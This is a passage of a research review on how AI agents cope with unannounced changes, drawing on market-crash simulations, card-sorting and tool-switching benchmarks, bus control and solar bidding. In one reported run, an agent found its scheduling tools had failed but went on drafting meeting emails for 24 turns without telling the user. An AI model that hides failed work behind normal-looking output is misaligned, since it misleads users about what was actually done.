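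The figure for DeepSeek is also less certain than it looks. It rests on nine answers per situation, although redrawing those answers at random changed the result only moderately, to between 15.8% and 18.1% in most cases. A bigger problem is that the models saw price falls of up to 6%, while the simulated price fell almost three times as far, and DeepSeek might behave differently in a crash that deep. Wang and Saxena ran a check in which a live model made each decision using the simulated prices, and the results matched. But that check used Luna and the false report, so it doesn't test whether DeepSeek would keep selling as the price fell.

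The simulated agents are more uniform than real ones would be. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, the false report caused a fall of at least 5% in 13% of runs with 400 agents, instead of in all of them. With 600 agents, it did so in 97% of runs. Differences between agents therefore make a crash less likely, but adding enough agents can cancel out the benefit. In the large selling program, splitting each sale into four smaller orders reduced the fall from 17.3% to 11.2%.

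The number 400 applies only to a thinly traded stock, since the agents together own about $12 million of it. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough for the false report to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the more than 150,000 agent accounts Robinhood has reported, but the comparison assumes they all hold the same stock and follow the same model.

Other simplifications make the simulated market safer than a real one. The value traders know that the stock is worth $100, and they never run out of money or become too afraid to buy, so the price always recovers. With half as many value traders, the large selling program made the price fall 18.4% without agents and 31.6% with them.

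I trust the results for the controls more than the size of the simulated crash. Across 15 versions of the market, the automatic halt and hard limits together kept the fall within 1.1 percentage points of its level without agents. These controls don't depend on the model's judgment, so they should work with models that Wang and Saxena never tested. But every agent in the simulation had them, and if only some brokers enforced such limits, agents at the others could still deepen a crash.

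### How alike different models' decisions are

The danger is greatest if models from different companies react alike, because customers then can't avoid it by choosing different providers. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks between February and November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock, they all recommended buying it 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a fall. Their errors had a correlation (ρ) of 0.96. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2ρ) = 1.03 independent voters, so asking all three was barely better than asking one.

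This overstates how alike the models were, because Zhang did not count "hold" as a call. DeepSeek recommended selling 205 times, but the other two models can both have made a call in no more than about 30 of those cases, so the comparison leaves out most of its disagreement with them. The errors also match almost automatically if all three models nearly always recommend buying. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how alike models seem depends on what one expects of independent models, and on which models and questions one compares.

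Zhang's models also agreed on buying after a fall, which would soften a crash. DeepSeek did the opposite in Wang and Saxena's test, but that test asked what to do with a holding after a five-minute drop, while Zhang asked for a daily opinion.

Ross and colleagues found that more capable models acted more alike, whether or not they came from the same company. They compared only seven models, so adding a few more could change the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similarity among larger models, but found that models from the same company were especially alike. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), however, reports that models given identical market data and news often made quite different forecasts.

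Much of this disagreement may come from what the models are reacting to. In *Fin-Bias* (2026), adding analysts' ratings to the prompt made many models agree with the ratings over 90% of the time. Wang and Saxena's models likewise agreed when reacting to the report of an investigation, but not when reacting to price changes alone. But news doesn't always produce agreement. When Wang and Saxena replayed two false reports that had once moved real markets, DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold, while Luna almost always held, usually because the reports were unconfirmed.

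Acting alike can also help a market adjust to a new regime. Ross and colleagues simulated a stock whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. The price followed these changes more closely when more language-model agents took part. But when every agent also read comments that wrongly described the value as 25–30% too high, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The comments included instructions to trade on the lower figure, so the error may have been partly due to agents following the prompt.

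There is little evidence from real markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites Federal Reserve experiments in which agents followed the crowd less than people did, and found no study that applied standard measures of herding to live trading by agents. Brokers could apply them to their own records by comparing how often accounts using the same model sell the same stock within minutes of a shock with how often accounts using different models do.

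## Tools and rules that change without notice

An agent running a company or trading shares can fail for many reasons besides a change in the rules. Simpler tests change only which rule or tool works, so it is easier to see whether an agent notices the change and stops doing what worked before.

### The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test

Psychologists have used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test since the 1940s to measure how well people abandon a rule that has stopped working. The player sees four reference cards that differ in the color, shape and number of their symbols, and matches each new card to one of them. Nobody tells the player which feature counts, and the only feedback is "correct" or "incorrect". After, say, ten correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning.

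A player who keeps matching by color after the rule has changed to shape makes a perseverative error. Researchers count these errors separately from other mistakes, so the test directly measures how much a player persists in an old habit. Even a perfect player makes about one of these errors per rule change, because a wrong match is the only sign that the rule has changed.

Studies of language models have reached opposite conclusions. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that four of five models did better than a group of 120 people, and the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, did about as well. But the six models tested in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) matched only 27% to 44% of cards correctly. Adults typically match 70% to 80%, and a player who always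 sorted by color would match about a third.

Much of the conflict comes from whether the model reasons before it answers. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, gave the same three models the test in four ways, with ten runs of 64 cards each. The table shows the average number of times per run that a model made ten correct matches in a row, which triggers a rule change. Five is close to the maximum, and 30 people averaged 4.7.

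| Model | Images, direct answer | Text, direct answer | Images, step-by-step reasoning | Text, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

When GPT-4o answered directly from text, seven of its ten runs never got far enough for the rule to change. The other three reached the rule change after about 12 cards, and the reported averages imply that each then made about 39 perseverative errors on the remaining 52 cards. A player who never dropped the old rule would make about that many, since the old and new rules pick the same card about a quarter of the time by chance. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o made fewer than two perseverative errors per change, and Claude made 1.3. When Hao and colleagues replaced the cards with alien star systems, the models did about as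 well, so they were probably not just recalling a famous test.

De Langis and colleagues ruled out step-by-step reasoning to match the time pressure on people who take the test. They also used older open models and changed the rule every 10 to 15 cards, whether or not the model had found it. Accuracy did not improve the longer a rule lasted, so these models mostly failed to learn the rules at all. That is a serious weakness, but it is little evidence of how well models switch rules, because a model has to learn one rule before its ability to switch to another can be tested.

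Readers can make the opposite mistake with the near-optimal results by taking them as evidence of habit persistence. Li and colleagues report that most of their models made more perseverative errors than other errors, but a player who makes almost no mistakes except the one that reveals each change will show the same pattern.

The format of the task also affects performance. Li and colleagues listed the model's earlier choices and their outcomes in every prompt, so the model didn't have to piece them together from a long conversation. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), the best reasoning models matched or beat 11 people when the cards were presented as text, but models generally did worse with images. Automatic notes restating the current situation tended to help, although the gains fell just short of statistical significance.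 Weaker models made most of their errors after finding the right rule, either by drifting away from it or by returning to a rule that the feedback had already shown to be wrong.

A capable model that reasons over text can switch rules about as well as a person when its only task is sorting cards. But an agent at work has other things to attend to, and nobody has told it that the rules will change.

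### Three groups of tools, one of which works

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts the card test to office tasks. The agent handles 90 requests in a row, such as finding a time for two colleagues to meet and drafting the invitation. It has three groups of five tools for finding a free slot. All 15 take the same inputs and differ only in name and description. Only one group works at a time, and tools in the other two return only a failure message.

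Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then saved the session and continued it in three ways. In one, group A started working again. In another, group C worked for the first time. In the third, group B kept working, which provided a no-shift control with the same history. After another 25 turns, Ye split the two changed sessions in three again, giving nine end points. Ye ran each model through the whole tree 16 times.

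The accuracy measure starts from the share of slot-finding calls that go to the working group in each period after turn 15. Multiplying these shares together gives the score:

accuracy = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

An agent that sends 80% of its calls to the working group in one period and 50% in the next scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. No agent can score 1, because it has to call a failing tool to discover a change. An agent that made one call per turn and tried the other groups in random order after a failure would average about 0.87 over the nine end points.

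The next table gives the results up to turn 65. Completion is the share of turns from 41 to 65 in which the agent used at least one working slot tool, used the supporting tools it needed, and did nothing forbidden, such as sending an email without permission.

| Model | Accuracy: B keeps working | Accuracy: back to A | Accuracy: new group C | Completion: B keeps working | Completion: back to A | Completion: new group C |
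|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 80% | 74% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 completed more of the work than DeepSeek because it kept calling several groups in the same turn, though its accuracy was much lower. An agent that called all three groups once every turn would complete every task, yet its accuracy over two periods would be only 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.11. GPT-5.5 also scored just 0.28 in the control, so most of its low accuracy was not caused by the second change.

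Calling every group is a reasonable precaution when a call only looks up a calendar. It would be a bad idea with tools that place orders, because three successful calls would result in three deliveries.

DeepSeek's results fit habit persistence better. It had clearly settled on group B by turn 40 in 12 of its 16 runs, and in those runs it went back to B whenever it failed to use group C. Gemini had settled on B in ten runs, and in those it went back to B in 93% of the turns when it failed to use C. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs, so its trouble with group C mostly reflects a failure to form a clear routine.

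Some DeepSeek runs never adapted to the changes. One used only group A tools, missing the changes to group B at turn 16 and group C at turn 41. At turn 41 it tried two group A tools, wrote "All failed.", took a meeting time from a time-zone tool and drafted the email anyway. It did the same for the next 24 turns. A user who read only the emails would have had no reason to suspect that the slot search had stopped working.

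All four models completed fewer tasks when the working group of tools was new than when it had worked before. The gap was 39 percentage points for MiMo. Going back to an old tool therefore seems much easier than trying one with no record of success. Claude Opus 4.8 still completed 99% of turns with the new group, though Ye tested it in only six runs.

Accuracy hardly changed for GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek when Ye reran one sequence of changes with a clearer error message, which said that the failed tool was temporarily unavailable. Ye did only four or five runs per model with the new message. By contrast, in Singh and colleagues' altered computer tasks, telling agents exactly what had changed recovered most of the loss. Ye's message may have helped less because it didn't say that another group of tools now worked.

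### An instruction to switch after a failure

A short instruction had a much larger effect. Ye told the agents to keep using the tool that had worked most recently, switch to a different group as soon as it failed, and not mix groups within a turn. Each model then went through the tree eight more times. A "missed turn" below is one in which group C was the working group for the first time and the agent never called it.

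| Model | Accuracy, default prompt | Accuracy, with instruction | Missed turns, default prompt | Missed turns, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

GPT-5.5's accuracy of 0.86 is about the highest possible for an agent that has to discover each change. But the rise from 0.14 overstates the practical benefit, because the instruction forbids mixing groups and the accuracy measure penalizes it. The fall in missed turns from 18% to zero is a fairer measure of GPT-5.5's gain. DeepSeek gained more because it had been missing the working group twice as often.

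These two models could track which group worked, but they didn't do so by default. Step-by-step reasoning revealed a similar gap between ability and default behavior in the card tests. In another of Ye's experiments, the default changed with the tool descriptions. GPT-5.5 called all five groups of cloud-storage tools every turn when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but called 1.15 on average when they were presented as rival providers. Its habit of calling several groups may therefore be a sensible response to not knowing whether the tools are interchangeable.

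The experiment doesn't show whether MiMo and Gemini lacked the ability or failed to follow the instruction. These two models scored lowest of the four on a general index of model capability, but four models are too few to establish that more capable models respond better to such prompts. For models that don't respond, Ye suggests further training or control from outside the model.

An operator therefore needs to test the agent with the default prompt, to see how it will behave if nobody anticipates the change, and again with a good instruction, to see how much of the problem they could fix just by changing the prompt.

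The instruction is also tailored to this test, where a working tool never fails by accident. If the right tool failed at random on one call in ten, an agent that switched after every failure would abandon it two or three times in 25 turns. That would waste only a few calls in a calendar search, but an agent that dropped a good supplier after one late delivery would be overreacting. The same trade-off separated the three-day and ten-day forecasts in the shop.

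### When the agent has to work out the new rule

In Ye's test, an agent can recover just by trying the other tools. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), released in October, the agent has to work out a new rule. For each case in a series, it picks one of four responses ordered from weak to strong. A hidden rule decides which response is best, and the agent can design its own test cases to find out how that rule works.

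Partway through each run, the benchmark replaces one factor in the agent's decisions and reverses the effect of another, without notifying the agent. For example, a bank's agent might have four ways to respond to a payment, from ignoring it to freezing the account. At first, large payments and new accounts are suspicious. After the change, the payment's destination matters instead of the account's age, and small payments are more suspicious than large ones.

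Wang and colleagues score the decisions so that random choices earn 0 and the best possible choices earn 100. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest of the eight models, with 67, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 62. Two weak models hardly learned even the first rule. The other six lost an average of 27 points immediately after the change, and by the end of the run they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

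In a control without the change, the average score was 6.2 points higher. This figure is much smaller than 27 because it covers whole runs, including the cases before the change, and counts models whose scores had little room to fall. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 14.7 points higher in the control, while GPT-6 Sol scored almost the same. So the change substantially lowered some capable models' scores over a whole run, but GPT-6 Sol's errors came mainly from difficulty learning any rule.

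More testing did not help by itself. When Wang and colleagues forced the agents to run a minimum number of test cases, the average number of different tests rose from 34 to 54, but scores fell by 2 points. Which cases an agent tests seems to matter more. Agents that repeated an old test after the change were better at identifying what had changed, probably because a different result from the same test is hard to explain except by a change.

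Agents found it harder to notice that a factor's effect had reversed than that one factor had replaced another. In 17.7% of runs they identified the replacement but missed the reversal, and the opposite happened in only 4.1%. After a reversal, payment size still matters, so part of the old belief remains true and an agent can easily keep the rest. In over a third of the runs that Wang and colleagues could assess, the agent described the same rule before and after the change. Habit persistence can thus affect an agent's beliefs as well as actions such as DeepSeek's return to group B.

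Most models scored higher when the record of past cases stayed in view, but Qwen3.8 27B scored lower and did much less testing of its own. Old evidence can therefore mislead an agent after a change, just as outdated advice in its stored notes can.

### Several changes at once

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, combined many kinds of change in a small grid world. The agent must collect three keys and open a door, but it sees only the squares around it, and some of what it sees is wrong. Every 25 steps, the "weather" can change how reliable the agent's moves are and how much energy they use. Every 50 steps, the game can move the agent elsewhere, and after 100 steps the agent's own abilities change.

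The four stronger models won between 34% and 50% of their games on the smallest grid, which has 36 squares, and between 26% and 38% on a grid of 100 squares. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attribute part of the difficulty to agents failing to adjust after a shift.

The win rates are weak evidence for that explanation. Larger grids are harder even if nothing changes, and the main experiment has no control with steady conditions. Many successful games also ended before most of the changes arrived. On the smallest grid, GPT-5 mini's wins took 23 steps on average, and the weather first changed after 25. The agent's log could also include the words "ENV SHIFT", so the changes weren't entirely unannounced.

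In separate tests, the researchers varied one difficulty at a time. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game in which it was moved every ten steps, perhaps because being moved helped it explore. With only five games per setting, the high win rate could easily be luck.

### Tools that fail without an error message

When a tool fails in Ye's test, it reports the failure. Real tools can also return a wrong answer that looks right, and an instruction to switch after a failure doesn't help an agent that doesn't recognize the failure.

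*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 327 retail tasks with 1,665 tools. The agent has to search for the tools it needs and chain at least five of them. The researchers replaced some of the useful tools with faulty ones. Some replacements returned an error, some did a similar but different job, and some silently returned nonsense, such as a refund status of "tuna". The researchers always left at least one route to the right answer.

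Silent failures did the most damage to every model in this comparison. Agents were also more likely to feed a faulty tool's output into another tool when the failure was silent, so one bad answer can spoil several later steps. The software rejected 12.0% of calls for using faulty output when failures were silent, compared with 9.7% when the faulty tools returned errors.

GPT-5.4 completed 51.9% of tasks with no tools replaced, about 30% when only one route remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest. The last figure reflects route length as well as detection, because a longer route is harder even for an agent that knows which tools are broken. The faulty tools were in place from the start of each task, so habits formed during the run can't explain the losses.

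When Liu and colleagues told agents to keep exploring after a wrong answer, most models gained less than 5 percentage points. In failed runs with faulty tools, agents made 71% of their unhelpful calls when they had already found a tool that could move the task forward. Their main difficulty was therefore often choosing among the tools they had found, and they tended to choose the ones they had found most recently.

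### Changes that the user announces

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests a change that should be much easier for an agent to notice. A simulated customer of a bank, shop or airline asks for one thing and then another, such as unlocking a card and then disputing a payment. The customer often states the new goal, and the tools work as before, so the agent doesn't have to infer the change from failures.

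GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of goal changes in the new airline tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. Gemini often continued with the old request for several turns. Announcing a change therefore does not always make an agent adapt to it, at least with a model from 2025.

The recovery rate measures whether the agent acknowledged the new goal without handing the customer to a person, not whether the customer got what they wanted. Claude recovered less often than GPT-4o on the airline tasks but had a higher overall score for completing them, 69.9% against 59.5%. Rana and colleagues also found that 89% of GPT-4o's tool calls in the new retail tasks were redundant, mostly because it repeated the same lookups.

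These rates aren't comparable with Ye's, because the models, tasks and measures all differ. Still, operators can sometimes announce a change that would otherwise be silent. A company that replaces its booking system knows when the switch will happen and which tools will stop working, so it can tell the agent that the old tools are gone and which new ones to use.

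## Bus control and energy bidding: agents against controllers tuned to the old conditions

Language-model agents often cope badly with change, but the alternatives may be worse. Many automatic controllers use reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Operators then usually freeze what the controller has learned, so if conditions change, it keeps acting as if they hadn't until someone retrains it. A language model might adapt at once, because it needs no training for the specific job and reads a new description of the situation before each decision. An experiment with household electricity supports this idea, but one with buses shows how it can fail.

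### Selling solar power after a price change

*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulates ten households that sell spare solar power to ten others, once a day for 100 days. Sellers can also sell to the grid for 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and buyers can buy from it for 20 cents, so any price in between is better for both. Each household names a price. The auction matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, and all matched households trade at a single price, halfway between the last matched bid and ask.

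In one version, GPT-5 mini chose the prices. Its prompt gave the household's role, the two grid prices, and its bids and results from the last ten rounds. Its main rival was an epsilon-greedy bandit, a simple learner that recorded the average reward from each price it had tried. The bandit usually chose the price with the best average and occasionally picked one at random. A third kind of bidder always chose a random price between the two grid prices.

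The model traded well from the first day. The bandit took about 40 days to reach a similar volume of trade, and after that the two performed alike.

Lotfi and colleagues then raised both grid prices by 7 cents, to 17 and 27 cents, and tested a mix of all three bidders without further training. The model's trades and gains hardly changed, but the bandit's fell so far that it did worse than random bidding.

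The bandit failed because it kept offering prices that had worked before. When only bandits traded, the price settled at about 16.5 cents. A buyer that still bids 16.5 cents after the change will rarely find a seller, because sellers can now get 17 cents from the grid. Sellers that still ask for 16.5 cents should be affected less, since the auction matches the lowest asks first and pays every seller the same price.

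### Whether the bandit was a fair rival

The experiment gave the model an advantage by putting the new grid prices in its prompt. The random bidder also switched to the new price range, but the bandit kept its old list of prices. A small design change would have fixed this. The bandit could learn how far between the two grid prices to bid, instead of a price in cents. A price of 16.5 cents is 65% of the way from 10 to 20, and the same rule gives 23.5 cents after the change. Because both grid prices rose by the same amount, everything the bandit had learned would still apply once the other traders had adjusted.

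A bandit that kept learning would also have been a fairer comparison, although this type of bandit adapts slowly after a change because it averages over its whole history. Suppose it has bid 16.5 cents on 60 days, saving 3.5 cents each time, and its second-best price has saved 2.5 cents on average. If bids of 16.5 cents now save nothing, their average takes 25 days to fall below 2.5 cents, and the bandit then tries another price whose average is also out of date. If each new result instead counted for 20% of the average, the bandit would abandon 16.5 cents after two days.

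Run and Ding list several standard ways for learners to track change, including discounting old results, using only recent ones, and restarting when they detect a change. Researchers are still improving these methods, as in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026). The bandit in the energy study used none of them, while the model's prompt automatically dropped anything older than ten rounds.

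The study therefore shows that a language model can skip a learning period of about 40 days and act on a change described in its prompt. It doesn't show whether the model would detect an unannounced change, such as half the buyers leaving, which would be closer to the silent tool changes in Ye's tests. Lotfi and colleagues leave comparisons with more advanced learners to future work.

The model's bidding also raised costs for buyers. When every household used the model, the price rose from about 14 to 18 cents over the 100 days and was still rising at the end, although theory predicts a price of 15 cents. Buyers' savings fell from 6 cents per kilowatt-hour to 2.

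### Training on more than one regime

A study of simulated wheat farming also favors language models. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026), a team of GPT-5.6 Luna agents decided when to water and fertilize a crop over 241 days. The researchers compared them with a reinforcement-learning controller trained on one year's weather in one place. The agents did about as well as the controller in those conditions. They did much better when the researchers changed the year, the location and the soil, and they used far less water and fertilizer. The change came between seasons, so the agents never had to abandon a routine partway through a run.

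Training a controller on a single season makes it fragile, but developers can train it on many. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports that a traffic-light controller trained on one traffic pattern performed worse when the pattern changed a lot. A controller trained on varied patterns still beat standard traffic-responsive signals, even in very unfamiliar traffic. A fair test of the language model's advantage would compare it with a controller trained on varied conditions.

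Language models may also perform worse to begin with. In *OracleTSC* (2026), language models without further training controlled traffic lights far worse than established reinforcement-learning controllers did. Further training reduced the average travel time under one small model, Llama 3 8B, from 74 seconds to 52.9, about the same as under strong conventional controllers.

### Keeping buses apart

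When a bus runs late, more passengers gather at the next stop, and picking them up delays it further. The bus behind finds fewer passengers and catches up, until the two arrive together and leave a long gap behind them. Controllers can prevent this by holding a bus at a stop for up to 90 seconds.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *LongBusBench*, tested language models at this job in eight-hour simulations of real Chinese bus routes. Every 15 minutes, the model chooses one of seven control programs. One program never holds buses. The other six use the formula

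holding time = gain × (gap behind − gap ahead)

with different gains and upper limits, and don't hold a bus if the result is negative. For example, if a bus is 200 seconds behind the bus in front and 400 seconds ahead of the next one, a gain of 0.5 gives 100 seconds, which a 60-second limit cuts to 60.

Hu and Wang also built MEMBus, which gives the model a memory containing a card for each program with results from earlier simulated days. Fixed rules, which don't use a language model, maintain the cards and recommend a program. The model, GPT-6 Luna with step-by-step reasoning switched off, reads the cards and can accept or reject the recommendation.

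In steady conditions, passengers waited 425 seconds on average with MEMBus, 879 when the model had no memory, and 1,066 when no buses were held. The average wait was 424 seconds with the best simple rule and between 423 and 473 with six controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The language model followed the recommendation every time in these conditions, so it added nothing to MEMBus. Hu and Wang compared MEMBus with the trained controllers only in steady conditions, so their results don't show which would adapt better to a change.

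### An old regime that goes away and comes back

In the regime-change experiment, the stored program is the best one for the first hour. Conditions then change for four hours, and the old regime returns for the last three. Nobody tells the agent about either change. During the middle period, the stored program is at least 10% worse than the best alternative, though still better than never holding a bus.

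The table gives average waits over the whole day on 16 routes. The last column shows how much of the gap between the stored program and a perfect switch each method closed.

| Who chooses the program | Average wait (s) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: no holding | 1,022 | Below zero |
| Nobody: stored program all day | 675 | 0% |
| Language model with lessons from past days (ExpeL-style) | 665 | 8% |
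| Language model with managed memory (MEMBus) | 633 | 37% |
| Online learner without a language model | 611 | 56% |
| Switch with hindsight | 560 | 100% |

The online learner is MEMBus's memory layer running alone, and its recommendations take effect automatically. Giving the language model the final decision made passengers wait about 22 seconds longer.

These 16 routes were chosen because earlier runs suggested that better memory would help there. On nine other routes, even the perfect switch would have saved only 2% to 3%, and MEMBus did about as well as the ExpeL-style agent.

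Hu and Wang also tested the model without the memory layer, giving it the outdated recommendation and live feedback from the route. The feedback alone wasn't enough to overcome the outdated advice. Passengers waited 22.8% longer than under the online learner, and the model did worse than the learner on all 16 routes. In the table, using the stored program all day did only 10% worse than the learner. If conditions were the same in both tests, the model with live feedback did worse than a controller that never changed anything. But the model may have faced harsher conditions, because in another test, never updating the cards led to waits about 23% longer than the learner's. In that case, the model did no better than if it had ignored the feedback.

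### How the memory layer detects the change

Each card predicts how many passengers should be waiting along the route at each point in the day if its program is running. At every 15-minute review, the memory layer compares this prediction with the actual queue:

z = |actual queue − predicted queue| / normal variation

The normal variation is at least 20% of the prediction and at least five passengers. A z above 4 counts as evidence against the card. For example, if the card predicts 100 waiting passengers and the normal variation is 20, a queue of 190 gives a z of 4.5.

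A card starts with three points of support. It loses one at each review with evidence against it and can regain one at a review with evidence in its favor. When the card reaches zero, which takes at least three reviews, the memory layer suspends it and tries up to four other programs for about half an hour each. The suspended card stays in storage and returns to use if the queue is close to its prediction again (a z of 2 or less) at two reviews in a row.

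MEMBus was slow to abandon the stored program, taking an average of 2.5 hours across the 25 routes, well over half of the four-hour change. The ExpeL-style agent took 3.75 hours. However, the memory layer suspended no cards by mistake during the first hour on the 16 routes.

MEMBus gained most when the old regime returned. In runs where the agent had abandoned the stored program, MEMBus went back to it 98% of the time, compared with 12% for the ExpeL-style agent. The experiment suits a system that stores old cards, since the system would not need to reuse them if the new regime never ended.

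### When old records outweigh current advice

Hu and Wang also tested a change that didn't reverse. Over seven simulated days, eight routes became steadily more overloaded, until holding buses did more harm than good. The memory layer updated its recommendation, but the model went from following it every time on the first day to 23% of the time on the seventh. In a simpler version, which updated the cards but never suspended them, the figure fell to 2%.

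Over the week, passengers waited 13.6% longer with the full system than with its scripted counterpart, and slightly longer than with no holding, though the second difference could be due to chance. The prompt grew by less than 3%, so a longer context is unlikely to be the cause. Hu and Wang argue that the model gave more weight to its original records, which showed that holding worked, than to the new advice to stop holding.

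The same reliance on records protected passengers in another test, in which the researchers replaced the recommendation with a bad one but left the records accurate. GPT-6 Luna rejected the bad recommendation in more than 90% of reviews, while two smaller models almost always accepted it. GPT-6 Luna could therefore check advice against its records, but it was much worse at recognizing when the records were out of date.

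That would also explain why the energy bidder did so well. Its prompt contained the new grid prices, so it was right to rely on the prompt, whereas the bus model's prompt contained detailed results from conditions that no longer applied. A direct test would reverse the two situations by leaving the old grid prices in the bidder's prompt and telling the bus model that its records came from a quieter week. The bus model also had its reasoning switched off. In the card-sorting tests, switching off reasoning made models much more likely to persist in old habits, so a model that reasons might trust old records less.

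Stale memory is a problem outside transport too. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 everyday situations in which new information made a stored fact outdated. The models often accepted questions that assumed the old fact was still true. They also struggled to see that one change could affect other memories, as when a move to another city makes a saved commute useless.

Storing a new fact doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents retrieved the correct, latest value in 55 difficult cases but failed to act on it in 45% of them. Letting a model rewrite its own memory can also reduce accuracy. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports 43.2% accuracy when a model kept rewriting its notes and 76.6% when it used the raw records. MEMBus avoids this risk by using fixed rules to write the cards,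 but those rules can also fail. When Hu and Wang planted a forged card with a believable queue prediction, the memory layer suspended it in 43 of 48 runs and then restored it in 42.

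## When high-stakes decisions can be delegated

The main argument for letting an agent make important decisions is that it often gets better average results. GPT-4o ran the Cambridge car company more profitably than people did, and the best Beer Game agents had slightly lower costs than the best student team. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* describes an experiment at Wharton and the business school INSEAD in which a simulated board of language-model agents and several human boards discussed the same business case. Evaluators rated the simulated board well above the human boards on decisions, use of evidence and planning. But they judged only the discussions, and nobody knows how the decisions would have turned out.

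Agents are also fast, which matters when prices move within minutes but much less for a finance chief who acts once a month. Human managers fail in crises too. The bank executives in the Cambridge game lost their jobs sooner than the students did, so it is fairer to compare an agent with whoever would otherwise decide than with an ideal manager.

The main argument against delegation is that an agent with better average results can still cause a rare loss that ends the company or that nobody can undo. Agents built on similar models may also suffer such losses at the same time. And an agent's good record usually comes from calm conditions, so it is weak evidence of what the agent would do in a crisis.

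### The break-even point

Suppose an agent earns 10 units a year more than a human manager in calm years and loses 60 more in a year with a shock. If the yearly probability of a shock is p, delegation pays on average when

10 × (1 − p) > 60 × p

Delegating to the agent has the higher expected return when the probability of a shock in a given year is below g / (g + L), where g is the agent's gain over the human in a calm year and L is its extra loss in a shock year. If g is 10 and L is 60, the break-even probability is 1 in 7; if L is 120, it is 1 in 13. If the human would lose more than the agent in a shock, L is negative and the agent is the better choice in every year.

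Calm years give a good estimate of g, but no estimate of L and only weak evidence about p, the probability of a shock. If p is 1 in 7, five calm years in a row still happen 46% of the time. It would take 20 calm years in a row to rule out a p that high with 95% confidence, and no company is likely to keep the same model that long.

Simulations can help estimate L. In EnterpriseArena, both finance professionals kept the lender in business for the full run, while models did so in only about 15% of their runs. This suggests L is large for that job, though two people are too few for a precise estimate.

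### When one loss ends the company

The break-even formula assumes that the company survives to the following year. Suppose the human manager earns 10 units in a calm year and loses 20 in a shock year, while the agent earns 20 and loses 80. The gaps are still 10 and 60. If one year in ten brings a shock, the agent averages 10 units a year and the human 7.

The owner takes out the profit each year and keeps a reserve of 80 in the company. Under the human manager, a shock reduces the reserve by 20, which the owner can easily replace. Under the agent, a shock uses up the whole reserve, and the company closes unless the owner can find another 80. The table shows the owner's expected total gain after subtracting any reserve lost.

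| Years | Human manager | Agent, if the owner can always refill the reserve | Agent, if the first shock closes the company | Chance that the agent's company survives without a refill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 50 | 41 | 59% |
| 10 | 70 | 100 | 65 | 35% |
| 20 | 140 | 200 | 88 | 12% |

The agent is the better choice over any period if the owner can always refill the reserve. Otherwise, the human manager is ahead from the ninth year, because a closed company earns nothing in the calm years that follow. A large investor with stakes in many companies might reasonably accept the agent's risk, but a family with one company should not.

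A hard limit on what the agent can commit could change the answer. Suppose it cut the agent's calm-year profit from 20 to 15 and its shock-year loss from 80 to 40. The agent would then average 9.5 units a year, still more than the human, and a single shock would leave half the reserve.

Spreading money across many agents helps less if they make the same mistakes. Wang and Saxena cite a study of a simulated prediction market in which ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. This implies an average correlation of about 0.68, by the same formula that gave 1.03 independent voters for Zhang's three stock-picking models. Investing in ten companies run by agents this similar would give an investor little more protection than investing in one.

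### What a good record can prove

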